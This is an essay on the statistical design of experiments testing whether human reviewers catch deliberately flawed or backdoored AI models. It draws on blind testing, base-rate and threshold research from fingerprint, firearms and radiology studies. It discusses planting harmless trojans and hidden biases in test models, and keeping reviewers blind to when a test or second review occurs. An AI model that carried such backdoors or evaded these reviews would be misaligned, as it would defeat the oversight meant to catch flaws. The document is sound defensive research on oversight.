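The group needs a reliable way to match results to the answer key. Neuman and colleagues marked some bullets with ultraviolet ink, which examiners couldn't see in ordinary light. They still had to exclude 12 comparisons because the ink had rubbed off or nobody had applied it. To identify a model file without altering it, the group can use a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents.

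The answer key can be wrong here too. In one Houston test, staff accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, but the key listed only cocaine.

#### Costs

Staff often cost more than materials. Houston spent about $29,000 on blood samples for its blind toxicology tests in 2018 but nothing on materials for firearms tests, because it already had the guns. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. A programme for AI models would also have to pay for computing and for the reviewers' time. If the group submits 20 test models a year, none of them intended for release, and each review takes two days, reviewers will spend 40 working days a year on them.

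Step 5 could also let a flaw through by withholding a useful tool from the review of a real model. A second reviewer with full access to the tool should therefore examine that model before release. This review must not influence the first verdict, and reviewers shouldn't learn that the second review happens only when the tool is withheld. If a second review of everything is too expensive, the organisation could begin with models whose failure would do little harm.

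Starting small makes sense. Houston began with toxicology and added other sections over three years, because each kind of evidence had its own packaging and paperwork, which the tests had to imitate. ANZPAA's *Double Blind System Testing*, a framework for forensic laboratories from a policing agency in Australia and New Zealand, also includes a trial before the full programme.

#### Ethics

A blind test deceives reviewers, and the programme can't ask their permission each time. Instead, they can give general consent, knowing that test models will sometimes appear but not when. The organisation should also explain beforehand who will see individual results. If a single miss can damage someone's career, reviewers will have a strong reason to flag everything, and the programme will change the flagging threshold it was meant to measure.

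Reviewers may accept blind testing more readily than managers expect. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* reports a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, who did not hold very strong views on blind testing. Examiners whose laboratories used it were significantly more positive about it than the others. They may have come to like it through experience, or laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to introduce it.

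The most serious risk is that a deliberately flawed model could end up in real use. Houston faced a similar risk with its false evidence. It limited its fake fingerprint cases to property and other nonviolent crimes, because laboratory rules kept those prints out of the state and federal databases, and it kept volunteers' DNA profiles out of the national database. For AI models, an automatic block on release is necessary but may fail, so the planted flaws should be harmless. A trojan that makes a network label a bullfrog as a fork is safer than one that makes it miss a tumour, and a language model can have a hidden bias towards submarines instead of a hidden tendency to help criminals.

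Even a well-hidden programme changes how reviewers work, because they know that any model might be a test. Hundl and colleagues observed that the gift cards made analysts unusually alert to fake cases. Some extra vigilance may be welcome in people who check AI models, but the results then apply to reviewers who expect tests. An organisation without such a programme shouldn't assume that its own reviewers perform as well.

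## Setting the share of flawed models

Nobody knows what share of the models that organisations review have serious flaws, but it is probably well below half. In an experiment, the researchers choose this share, called the base rate. It determines how many accusations are right, and it can also change how readily people accuse a model of being flawed.

### How many accusations are right

In the heat-map example, overseers without maps flagged 60% of the flawed models and 20% of the clean ones. Maps that only made overseers more suspicious raised these rates to 80% and 40%. Suppose the same overseers review 1,000 models, 20 of them flawed. The table compares the results with those of a study in which 500 of the 1,000 are flawed.

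| | 20 flawed: right and wrong accusations | Share right | 500 flawed: right and wrong accusations | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without heat maps | 12 and 196 | 5.8% | 300 and 100 | 75% |
| Heat maps that only raise suspicion | 16 and 392 | 3.9% | 400 and 200 | 67% |
| Heat maps that improve discernment | 16 and 196 | 7.5% | 400 and 100 | 80% |

With hit rate H, false-alarm rate F and base rate p, the calculation is:

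share of accusations that are right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

At a base rate of 2%, there are 49 clean models for every flawed one, so most accusations will be wrong unless overseers flag flawed models at more than 49 times the rate of clean ones. With a hit rate of 60%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1.2%, which requires a d' of about 2.5. Even experts can fall far short of the 49-to-1 ratio. In the fingerprint experiment by Robson and colleagues, about half the pairs matched, and 86% of the experts' "same finger" verdicts were right. At the same error rates, about 12% would have been right if only 2% of the pairs had matched.

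A review can be useful even if most of its accusations are wrong. Without heat maps, the overseers narrow 1,000 models down to 208 for closer inspection, and those 208 include 12 of the 20 flawed ones. The maps that only raise suspicion add another 200 models, 4 of them flawed. That is 2%, the same share as among all 1,000 models.

### The best threshold

Whether those 4 extra catches are worth 196 extra false alarms depends on the costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold and apply it to people who check the work of AI systems. For models, it reads:

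β* = (share clean / share flawed) × (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)

V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. β* is a likelihood ratio. An overseer should flag a model when the evidence is more than β* times as probable for a flawed model as for a clean one. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, this ratio can be converted into the threshold c:

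c* = ln(β*) / d'

Suppose that 2% of models are flawed, that a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and that correct verdicts have no value of their own. Then β* is 49 and its natural logarithm is 3.89. For an overseer with a d' of 1.1, the best threshold is 3.54 standard deviations above the midpoint. This overseer would flag about one in 700 flawed models and almost no clean ones. Flagging so few makes sense because passing all 1,000 models produces only 20 errors, while the overseers without heat maps make 204 (8 misses and 196 false alarms).

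False alarms and misses rarely do equal harm. A false alarm may lead to a few days of extra checks, whereas a miss may put a harmful model into use. The next table counts each false alarm as 1 and shows the total for the 1,000 reviewed models when each miss counts as 1, 20 or 100.

| | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every model | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Without heat maps | 204 | 356 | 996 |
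| Heat maps that only raise suspicion | 396 | 472 | 792 |
| Heat maps that improve discernment | 200 | 276 | 596 |
| Flag every model | 980 | 980 | 980 |

Heat maps that only make people more suspicious help if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise do harm. Researchers who find that heat maps lower the threshold for flagging a model therefore can't call this an improvement or a bias without stating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Heat maps that help people tell flawed models from sound ones are better than no maps however bad a miss is, but if a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, passing every model is better still.

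Participants also need to know how bad each kind of error is, or they will each assume something different. Experimenters can use points to tell them, but should adjust the points to the study's base rate. If a miss is really 100 times as bad as a false alarm and 2% of real models are flawed, β* is 0.49. In a study where half the models are flawed, deducting about 2 points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm gives the same β*. Deducting 100 points for a miss instead would teach participants to flag nearly every model.

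The advice almost never to flag also depends on assuming that suspicion varies equally among flawed and clean models. If it varies 1.5 times as much among flawed models, an overseer who starts from the same 60% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate should flag about 9% of flawed models, even if misses and false alarms are equally bad. That overseer would flag fewer than one in 1,000 clean models. When flawed models are rare, a tool may help most by making a few flaws unmistakable.

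### Why people miss rare targets

Experience pushes people's thresholds in the same direction as β*, even though they don't calculate it. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people who search pictures for an object miss it much more often when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a later experiment, Wolfe's group had people look for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of airport baggage. People missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because they became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

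*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of trials and one with targets in 40% to 60%. In some experiments, changing the share of targets alone has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40%. On average, the threshold for reporting a target was higher when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations of the variation between participants. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could easily be due to chance. The direction of the shift in threshold isn't in much doubt, but 1.80 may be too high because small studies tended to report larger shifts. The analysis also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because the researchers lacked the data to include them.

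The same thing happens when people compare fingerprints. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, asked 287 people to judge whether 100 pairs of prints matched, with 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs being true matches. People missed more matches when matches were rare and made more false alarms when matches were common, again mostly because their threshold for calling a match moved. The effect appeared only in the half of the sample who learned after each pair whether they had been right.

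A follow-up by Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, compared forensic science trainees with untrained people. All of the roughly 220 participants received feedback.

| Share of pairs that match | Misses | False alarms | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 45% | −0.24 |
| 90% | 13% | 70% | −0.90 |

The average rates give a d' of about 0.68 in the first condition and 0.60 in the second, and the researchers found no reliable effect on sensitivity. Trainees were slightly better than novices at telling matching prints from non-matching ones, but their threshold shifted just as much. Having participants compare the prints region by region didn't help either. Matches are probably common in real fingerprint work, so examiners may be too ready to declare a match. Overseers who rarely see a flawed model would instead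 be too reluctant to call a model flawed.

Some evidence comes from professionals at work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers estimates that rarity may explain about half of the cancers missed in screening. The estimate is rough because a special session differs from clinical work in other ways too. For instance, radiologists may have more time, and they know they are in a study.

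Each kind of flaw may also have its own base rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 2% of models are flawed and there are twenty equally common kinds of flaw, each kind occurs in one model in 1,000. An overseer may then stay alert to the familiar kinds and miss the others.

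*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. There are also explanations for the effect other than a higher threshold. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who seldom see a target start to answer faster, and their misses are easy to reduce. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to lapses of attention. Judging a whole model takes much longer than glancing at a picture, so hasty answers may matter less in model reviews and wandering attention more, though no study cited here has tested this.

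#### The role of feedback

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in the threshold was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people received feedback after every trial. People who are told that nearly all their "nothing there" verdicts were right learn that targets are rare, while people who get no feedback have to guess how common targets are.

Withholding feedback can reverse the effect. In some experiments, people sorted items one at a time into categories with no sharp boundary between them. When one category became rare and they got no feedback, they began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. An overseer who has seen thirty sound models in a row might similarly start to count harmless oddities as flaws. In picture searches, withholding feedback has usually weakened or removed the effect rather than reversing it.

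An interpretability study should withhold feedback, so lowering the share of flawed models may not be enough to reproduce the caution of an experienced reviewer who knows that flaws are rare.

#### Remedies

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe's group tried, such as having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback led people to find more of the rare ones. The bursts also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

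*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* had more success by scattering occasional known targets among the ordinary trials and giving feedback after each one. The benefit depended on how often these targets were of the same kind as the rare one, so practice with one kind did little for another. If an organisation seeds its reviews with models that rely on source tags, reviewers may get better only at catching that flaw.

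### Shifting the threshold from case to case

An overseer's threshold can also change from one model to the next. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) analyses this problem for fingerprint examiners. Suppose an examiner sees a strong but not decisive resemblance between two prints and then learns that the suspect has confessed. The confession makes a match more probable, but it doesn't affect how similar two prints from the same finger, or from different fingers, tend to look. If the examiner then accepts less resemblance, they may well be right more often, but their identification becomes weaker evidence.

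Thompson fitted a signal detection model to the results of a large test of fingerprint examiners. The examiners' threshold for reporting a match was 2.97 standard deviations above the average similarity of prints from different fingers. At that threshold, a reported match is about 500 times as likely if the prints come from the same finger as if they don't. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 halves that ratio, and lowering it to 2.0 reduces it to 38.7. The ratio falls because a lower threshold multiplies the very rare false matches, while true matches are already fairly common and can't increase much.

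Thompson then put this examiner into an imaginary legal system with one eyewitness, who picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the eyewitness and the examiner identify the suspect, and convicts half the time if the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the prints are inconclusive. A correct verdict scores +1, acquitting a guilty person scores −1, and convicting an innocent person scores −10. The table gives the total score per 100 suspects for three of the thresholds. When the examiner's threshold for a match is lowered, the threshold for ruling a suspect out is lowered too.

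| Threshold for a match | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Score if 10% are guilty | Score if 50% are guilty | Score if 90% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 53.2% | 0.6% | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 | 62.4% | 1.6% | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 1.75 | 76.4% | 8.1% | 15 | 32 | 49 |

The last column supports examiners who shift their threshold. If nearly all suspects are guilty, a low threshold gives the best total, as the formula for β* implies. Thompson nevertheless objects to shifting the threshold case by case. Examiners hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and weighing the whole case isn't the examiner's job. An innocent person would also face a greater risk of conviction just because most other suspects were guilty. Examiners who shift their threshold anyway should at least disclose that they do.

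The figures come from a deliberately simple model, and Thompson acknowledges that little is known about how examiners set thresholds in real casework. But the main result holds whenever two bell curves overlap and the threshold lies between them. In the heat-map example, a flag triples the odds that a model is flawed if overseers use the higher threshold, but only doubles the odds if they use the lower one. A manager who receives the flag can't tell which threshold the overseer used.

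In AI oversight, it seems better to set the threshold openly for a whole class of models than to let each overseer adjust it after hearing rumours about a supplier. For instance, an organisation might accept more false alarms for all medical models. Overseers could also report how strong the evidence is and leave the decision to someone who knows the base rate and the consequences of errors. Many European forensic laboratories work roughly this way. Thompson warns that background information may still distort an examiner's estimate of the strength, so overseers would still need blinding.

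### Which share to use in a study

A study comparing sensitivity (d') with and without a tool is most efficient when half of its models are flawed. d' is calculated from both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and a handful of flawed models gives a poor estimate of the hit rate. When overseers flag 60% of flawed models and 20% of unflawed ones, a study in which 10% of the models are flawed needs about 2.5 times as many verdicts as a balanced study to reach the same precision, and one in which 2% are flawed needs about 11 times as many.

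Robson and colleagues also recommend equal shares, for a different reason. They simulated fingerprint tests with 24 pairs each and varied the number that matched from 3 to 21. When most pairs matched, the experts' advantage over novices in percentage correct shrank, because the experts were cautious about declaring a match and the novices were not. The difference in d' hardly changed, though it varied more when very few or nearly all pairs matched.

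The drawback of equal shares is that reviewers may use a different threshold in real work. A hit rate of 80% in a balanced study could be much lower when only one model in fifty is flawed. The table at the start of this section applied the same hit and false-alarm rates to both base rates, which helps show the arithmetic but poorly predicts how reviewers would behave.

A realistic share avoids this problem but is impractical for most experiments on whole models. If 2% of models are flawed, someone who judges 40 of them has a 45% chance of never seeing a flawed one. A realistic share is more feasible when participants judge single outputs. Experimenters also have to guess what share is realistic.

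If participants aren't told what share of the models is flawed, many will assume that half are, or at least that some must be. If they are told that half are flawed, they may keep count and choose their last few verdicts to make the totals equal. Experimenters can remove the reason to count by deciding at random, independently for each model, whether it is flawed, and telling participants that they did so.

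Researchers can also vary the share of flawed models between participants, with perhaps 10% flawed for some and 50% for others, as Growns and Kukucka did with fingerprints. Each share must be equally common among people with and without the tool. Varying the share shows whether the tool still helps when flaws are rare, but it leaves fewer participants in each group.

If a study has enough money, it is best to run two phases. The first uses equal numbers of flawed and sound models to measure how much the tool improves sensitivity. The second uses a low share of flawed models, preferably in ordinary review work, to measure the threshold people adopt there. The mammography study followed a similar plan in reverse order and used the same 100 cases in both settings. People may remember a model they have examined for hours, so an interpretability study should use different models or different reviewers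 in each phase.

The second phase will contain too few flawed models for a reliable hit rate, but plenty of clean ones for a false-alarm rate. The researchers can then estimate the hit rate from the sensitivity found in the first phase:

z(H) = d' + z(F)

Suppose d' was 1.1 in the first phase and reviewers flag 5% of the clean models in the second. The predicted hit rate is then 29%. Among 1,000 models with 20 flawed, reviewers would correctly flag about 6 and wrongly flag 49, so about 11% of their flags would be right. The prediction assumes that the distributions of reviewers' suspicion for clean and flawed models are equally wide, and that sensitivity stays the same when flaws are rare. If reviewers' attention wanders during long runs of clean models, they will catch fewer flaws than predicted. The few flawed models in the second phase can at least reveal a large shortfall.

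## Sample size, inconclusive answers and missing data

The predicted hit rate of 29% relied on the first phase's d' being exactly 1.1, but a small study can't measure d' that precisely. If overseers flag 12 of 20 flawed models and 4 of 20 clean ones, as they did without maps in the heat-map example, the 95% confidence interval for their d' runs from about 0.26 to 1.93. At the lower end they are close to guessing, and at the upper end they are as good at their task as the fingerprint experts tested by Robson and colleagues were at theirs.

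### How many judgments a study needs

With n_F judgments of flawed models and n_C judgments of clean ones, the sampling variance of d' is approximately:

variance of d' = H(1 − H) / (n_F × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n_C × φ(z(F))²)

The term H(1 − H)/n_F is the usual variance of a proportion. Dividing it by the squared height of the bell curve, φ, converts it to the scale of z, on which a percentage point matters more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. With 60% hits, 20% false alarms and n judgments of each kind, the two terms are 1.61/n and 2.04/n, so the variance is 3.65/n. For n = 20, the variance is 0.18 and its square root, the standard error, is 0.43. The confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

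Now suppose researchers want to detect a gain of 0.5 in d', which would raise hits from 60% to about 77% if false alarms stayed at 20%. They compare a group with the tool and a group without it, so the variances of the two groups add up to about 7.3/n. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gain is real. At the usual 5% significance level, the gain then has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84):

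n = 2.8² × 7.3 / 0.5² ≈ 230

The study therefore needs 230 judgments of flawed models and 230 of clean ones in each condition, or 920 in all. The figure of 230 is slightly too low, because the variance grows as the hit rate rises. Using 77% hits for the group with the tool gives 240 instead. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many judgments.

Researchers can calculate the sample size they need in minutes, but they often don't. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies that tested whether firearms examiners can tell which gun fired a bullet or cartridge case, and found none in which the researchers had worked out beforehand how many examiners, guns and bullets they needed.

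### People and models are both samples

The figure of 230 holds only if the judgments are independent of one another. Suppose 46 people in each condition judge the same five flawed and five clean models. Each condition then yields 230 judgments of flawed models and 230 of clean ones, but the sample contains only five flaws. If one flaw is glaring, nearly everyone will flag it, and the 46th person's verdict on it tells the researchers almost nothing about other flaws.

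Fingerprint data show how strongly errors can cluster. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 5.3% of the matching pairs they saw. If these errors were spread evenly over the pairs, two examiners would both make the error on the same pair about 0.3% of the time. The researchers estimated 0.85%, about three times as often, because some prints were distorted in ways that misled many examiners. The same examiner may also repeat an error. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 72 of the examiners judged some of the same pairs again seven months later and repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions.

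If both groups judge the same models, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, since a hard model is hard for both groups. But the tool may help with some flaws and not with others, and that variation doesn't cancel out. Suppose a tool raises d' by 0.5 on average, but the gain varies between flaws with a standard deviation of 0.5. With five flaws, the average gain has a standard error of at least 0.5/√5, or 0.22, however many people take part. For 80% power, the standard error would have to be below 0.18. The table shows how many judgments of flawed models each condition needs for that power. Each condition also needs the same number of judgments of clean models.

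| Different flaws in the study | Judgments of flawed models per condition |
|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough |
| 8 | About 12,000 |
| 12 | About 660 |
| 24 | About 340 |
| No limit | About 230 |

Differences between people and between clean models would raise these figures further. A study with five flaws can still show that a tool helps people find those five, but it can't support a claim about flaws in general. When money is short, it is usually better spent on another flawed model than on another participant.

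Radiologists have faced this problem for decades, because a new kind of scan has to work for doctors and patients outside the study. In their multi-reader, multi-case designs, several doctors (readers) judge the same set of scans (cases), and the analysis treats both as samples from larger populations. Cuellar and colleagues recommend these designs for firearms studies and point to iMRMC, a free program from the US Food and Drug Administration that calculates the sample size.

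For yes/no verdicts on models, researchers can use a regression of this kind:

z(P) = a + b × tool + d' × flawed + g × tool × flawed + person + model

P is the probability that a given person flags a given model. "Tool" is 1 if the person has the interpretability output and 0 otherwise, and "flawed" is 1 for flawed models and 0 for clean ones. b is how much the tool changes people's readiness to flag any model, and g is the gain in d'. The last two terms are random amounts that account for some people being more suspicious than others and some models looking more suspicious than others. A full version also lets g vary between people and between flaws, which widens the confidence interval for g to the proper size.

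Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, used a different method on the data from Ulery and colleagues. They simulated the whole experiment many times with different error rates and kept the rates that closely reproduced the real results. This avoided having to specify how all 17,121 decisions depended on one another, which would have required a 17,121-by-17,121 table. Their estimates mostly agreed with the published ones, but the ranges of uncertainty were much wider.

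In radiology studies, each reader often judges every case both with and without the new scan. That works badly for whole models, because people will remember a flaw they have already found. A better design has each person judge each model only once, using the tool for half of the models, and swaps the halves for the next person, so that every person and every model appears in both conditions. However, people may apply what they learned from a heat map to later models that they judge without one. If that seems likely, it is safer to have one group use the tool and another work without it, although this requires more people.

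### Preregistration

Researchers can analyse the same answers in many defensible ways, and the result may depend on which one they choose. A dispute about handwriting examiners shows by how much. In a study of 86 examiners, 114 of 3,713 judgments of samples from different writers were definite but wrong claims of a single writer, a false-positive rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, recalculated it:

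| Counting rule | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| As published | 3.1% |
| Leave out inconclusive answers | 3.6% |
| Also count "probably the same writer" as an error | 8.2% |
| Also leave out examiners who didn't finish | 9.1% |

*Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), by the study's own researchers, puts the third figure at 9.3% and points out that the study's appendices already reported several such rates. It argues that there is no single error rate and that Kukucka had picked the rules that gave a high one. Kukucka could reply that the published headline rate was low because of the rule used to calculate it.

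Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. This prevents them from choosing a rule after they have seen the answers, though it doesn't settle which rule is right. For an interpretability study, the plan should fix the main measure, the sample size, the correction for extreme rates, the grounds for excluding participants, the score for a hit with the wrong reason, and the treatment of inconclusive and missing answers. The researchers can still try other analyses if they label them as unplanned.

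### Claims that a tool doesn't help

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a tool is useless. With 20 judgments of flawed models and 20 of clean models per condition, the standard error of the gain is 0.60, so even a real gain of 0.5 would usually not be significant.

To support a claim of no benefit, researchers can use an equivalence test. First they decide on the smallest gain that would matter in practice, say 0.5. Then they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gain and check that it lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. (This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each limit, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%.)

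Suppose the observed gain is 0.1. With 230 independent judgments of each kind per condition, the interval runs from −0.19 to +0.39, so the researchers can rule out a gain of 0.5. With 20 of each kind, it runs from −0.89 to +1.09, so they can't rule out a gain or a loss of that size. Even the larger study will demonstrate equivalence only about three times in four if the tool truly makes no difference.

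The 0.5 limit needs a justification, since a wide limit makes equivalence easy to show. An organisation that would pay for a tool that raises d' by 0.2 learns little from a test with limits of 0.5. The limit also belongs in the preregistered plan.

### No false alarms on 30 clean models

Suppose an overseer passes all 30 clean models in a test. The observed false-alarm rate is zero, but the true rate could still be almost 10%. If the true rate were F, the chance of no false alarms on 30 models would be (1 − F)³⁰. That chance is 5%, the usual cut-off, when F is 9.5%, so 9.5% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A quick approximation to this limit is 3 divided by the number of clean models.

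When flawed models are rare, a limit of 9.5% on the false alarm rate is far too high. In the earlier example with 2% flawed models and a 60% hit rate, the false alarm rate had to stay below 1.2% for most accusations to be right. Showing that it does would require testing about 250 clean models with no false alarms. Thirty people who each pass the same clean model don't count as 30 models, because that model may be less likely than most clean models to cause a false alarm.

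The same arithmetic limits conclusions about individuals. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, 164 of the 169 examiners never matched a print to the wrong finger. But each examiner saw only about 33 non-matching pairs, so one who made no false matches could still have a true false-match rate of almost 9%. The researchers therefore didn't try to estimate this rate for each examiner.

### Error rates of fingerprint and firearms examiners

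Ulery and colleagues chose difficult pairs of fingerprints, searching an FBI database of 580 million fingers for close lookalikes to use in the non-matching pairs. Examiners first decided whether the crime-scene print was clear enough to use, then declared a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. They made 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons (0.1%) but wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs. Only five examiners made a false match, while 85% made at least one wrong exclusion. No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that an independent second examiner would have caught all six.

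An FBI-sponsored follow-up, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons* (2025), tested 156 examiners with pairs from a newer and larger database. The false-match rate was 0.2%, and examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of matching pairs. The 4.2% figure also counts prints that examiners had rejected as unusable, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 7.5%. Without those prints, it is about 5.0%.

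One participant made most of the false matches in the follow-up. Without that person, the published error rate would have been less than half as high.

In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) found errors similarly concentrated among a few people. They sent bullets and cartridge cases to 173 volunteer examiners, who made 8,640 comparisons. The types of guns and ammunition used made comparison hard. For bullets, examiners declared 20 false matches in 2,842 comparisons of non-matching sets (0.7%). Ten people made all 20, and one of them made 4 in 18 comparisons. Four out of five examiners made no errors of any kind on bullets.

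Because examiners differed so much, Monson and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which gives each examiner an individual error rate. Their 95% confidence interval for the rate of false bullet matches runs from 0.3% to 1.4%, while a standard method that treats all comparisons as independent gives 0.4% to 1.1%. Even the wider interval doesn't account for all the bullets coming from 38 guns.

One participant can distort the average in an interpretability study. Suppose 20 people each judge ten clean models. If 19 of them flag one model each and the last person flags all ten, the average false-alarm rate is 14.5%, although nearly everyone has a rate of 10%. If that last person is in the group with feature labels, the labels will seem to cause false alarms. Researchers should therefore show how errors are distributed over participants and check whether the conclusion holds without the most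 error-prone one. They should still include that person in the main result, since real review teams include such people too.

### How to count inconclusive answers

An overseer may be unable to decide whether a model is flawed. Suppose overseers judge 100 clean models, flag 5 as flawed, pass 65 and call 30 inconclusive. Their error rate is 5% if the inconclusive answers stay in the total without counting as errors (5/100), about 7% if researchers leave them out (5/70), and 35% if they count as errors (35/100).

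The choice of rule matters even more in the forensic studies. The table applies the three rules to the published counts, excluding items that examiners rejected as unusable. Hendricks and Neumann reprint the full counts for the 2011 fingerprint study.

| Study and type of error | Not errors | Left out | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints 2011, false match | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fingerprints 2011, wrong exclusion | 7.5% | 14% | 55% |
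| Fingerprints 2025, false match | 0.2% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Fingerprints 2025, wrong exclusion | 5.0% | 6.3% | 26% |
| Bullets 2022, false match | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Bullets 2022, wrong exclusion | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23% |

*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews the arguments. Supporters of the lowest figure say that an inconclusive answer implicates nobody and may correctly reflect poor evidence, and that examiners would make more real mistakes if they had to give a verdict on every smudge. The low figure also measures something useful, which is how often a non-matching pair leads to a false match. However, an examiner who calls everything inconclusive would have an error rate of zero and be of no use.

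Leaving out inconclusive answers makes the error rate the share of definite verdicts that were wrong. A 2016 report by the US president's science advisers suggested this rule, which suits people who act only on definite verdicts. But examiners can lower their error rate by declining hard cases, and the rate doesn't show how many they declined.

The case for counting inconclusive answers as errors is that examiners may use them to avoid risk. On this view, an examiner who gives no verdict on a print that contains enough information for one lacks skill or nerve. Dror and Scurich proposed that a panel of experts, or the majority of the examiners in a study, should decide which items deserve an inconclusive answer, and that any other answer to those items should also count as an error. Swofford and colleagues object that this measures agreement with other experts instead of accuracy. An examiner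 who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about whether two prints come from the same finger, so in their view the answer is neither right nor wrong.

They recommend publishing the whole table of answers for matching and non-matching items. In an imaginary example, two methods each have 1% false matches and 1% wrong exclusions. The first method gives inconclusive results for 40% of non-matching pairs and 10% of matching pairs, and the second does the reverse. An inconclusive result therefore suggests that the prints don't match if it comes from the first method, and that they do if it comes from the second. This difference doesn't appear in the error rates. In real data from the study by Monson and colleagues, 65% of the comparisons of non-matching bullets were inconclusive, compared with 20% of those of matching bullets, so an inconclusive answer was modest evidence that the bullets came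 from different guns.

Researchers are right to publish everything, but a study that compares two tools also needs a main measure. Signal detection theory offers one, called d'. As *How to make better forensic decisions* explains, people who may answer "inconclusive" use two thresholds. They flag a model if their suspicion exceeds the upper threshold, pass it if their suspicion falls below the lower one, and otherwise answer "inconclusive". "Inconclusive" is therefore the middle of a three-point rating scale, so researchers can calculate d' at each threshold.

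Suppose the overseers in the example also judge 100 flawed models, of which they flag 29, pass 24 and call 47 inconclusive.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Hits | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper threshold: only a flag counts as a flag | 29% | 5% | 1.09 |
| Lower threshold: "inconclusive" also counts as a flag | 76% | 35% | 1.09 |
| Left out | 55% | 7% | 1.58 |
| Always correct | 76% | 5% | 2.35 |
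| Always an error | 29% | 35% | −0.17 |

Both thresholds give the same d', as expected if suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. The other three rules distort it badly. Leaving out inconclusive answers adds 0.5 to d', as much as the gain that 920 judgments were supposed to be enough to detect. If heat maps only made people call more of the hard models inconclusive, a study that left out those answers could report a large benefit that didn't exist.

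The number of inconclusive answers matters in its own right because each may require days of further checks. A tool that resolves uncertain cases without adding errors usually also raises d', but a tool can shift the upper and lower thresholds by different amounts. Researchers can assign a penalty to an inconclusive answer, as they do to a miss or a false alarm. Alternatively, they can use the six-point rating scale, which has no middle value, so everyone must lean one way or the other but need not claim certainty.

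### Volunteers and unanswered questions

Critics of the forensic studies argue that the published error rates are too low because the participants were unrepresentative and many answers are missing. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, note that all the studies they know of used volunteers. Examiners who doubt their own skill may not volunteer. In the study by Monson and colleagues, 256 examiners expressed interest and 173 took part.

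Khan and Carriquiry also criticise that study's entry requirements. They looked up 60 firearms experts involved in court cases and found that only 38% both belonged to the main professional association and worked for a public employer. But Monson and colleagues write that participants didn't have to belong to the association, and 18 participants said their laboratory wasn't accredited. The sample was probably less restricted than Khan and Carriquiry assume, though it was still made up of volunteers.

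Missing answers are the more serious problem, because people may skip the questions they would get wrong. In six sets of results that Khan and Carriquiry examined, between 23% and 34% of the people who signed up never answered anything. Those who did answer skipped between almost none and more than a third of their comparisons.

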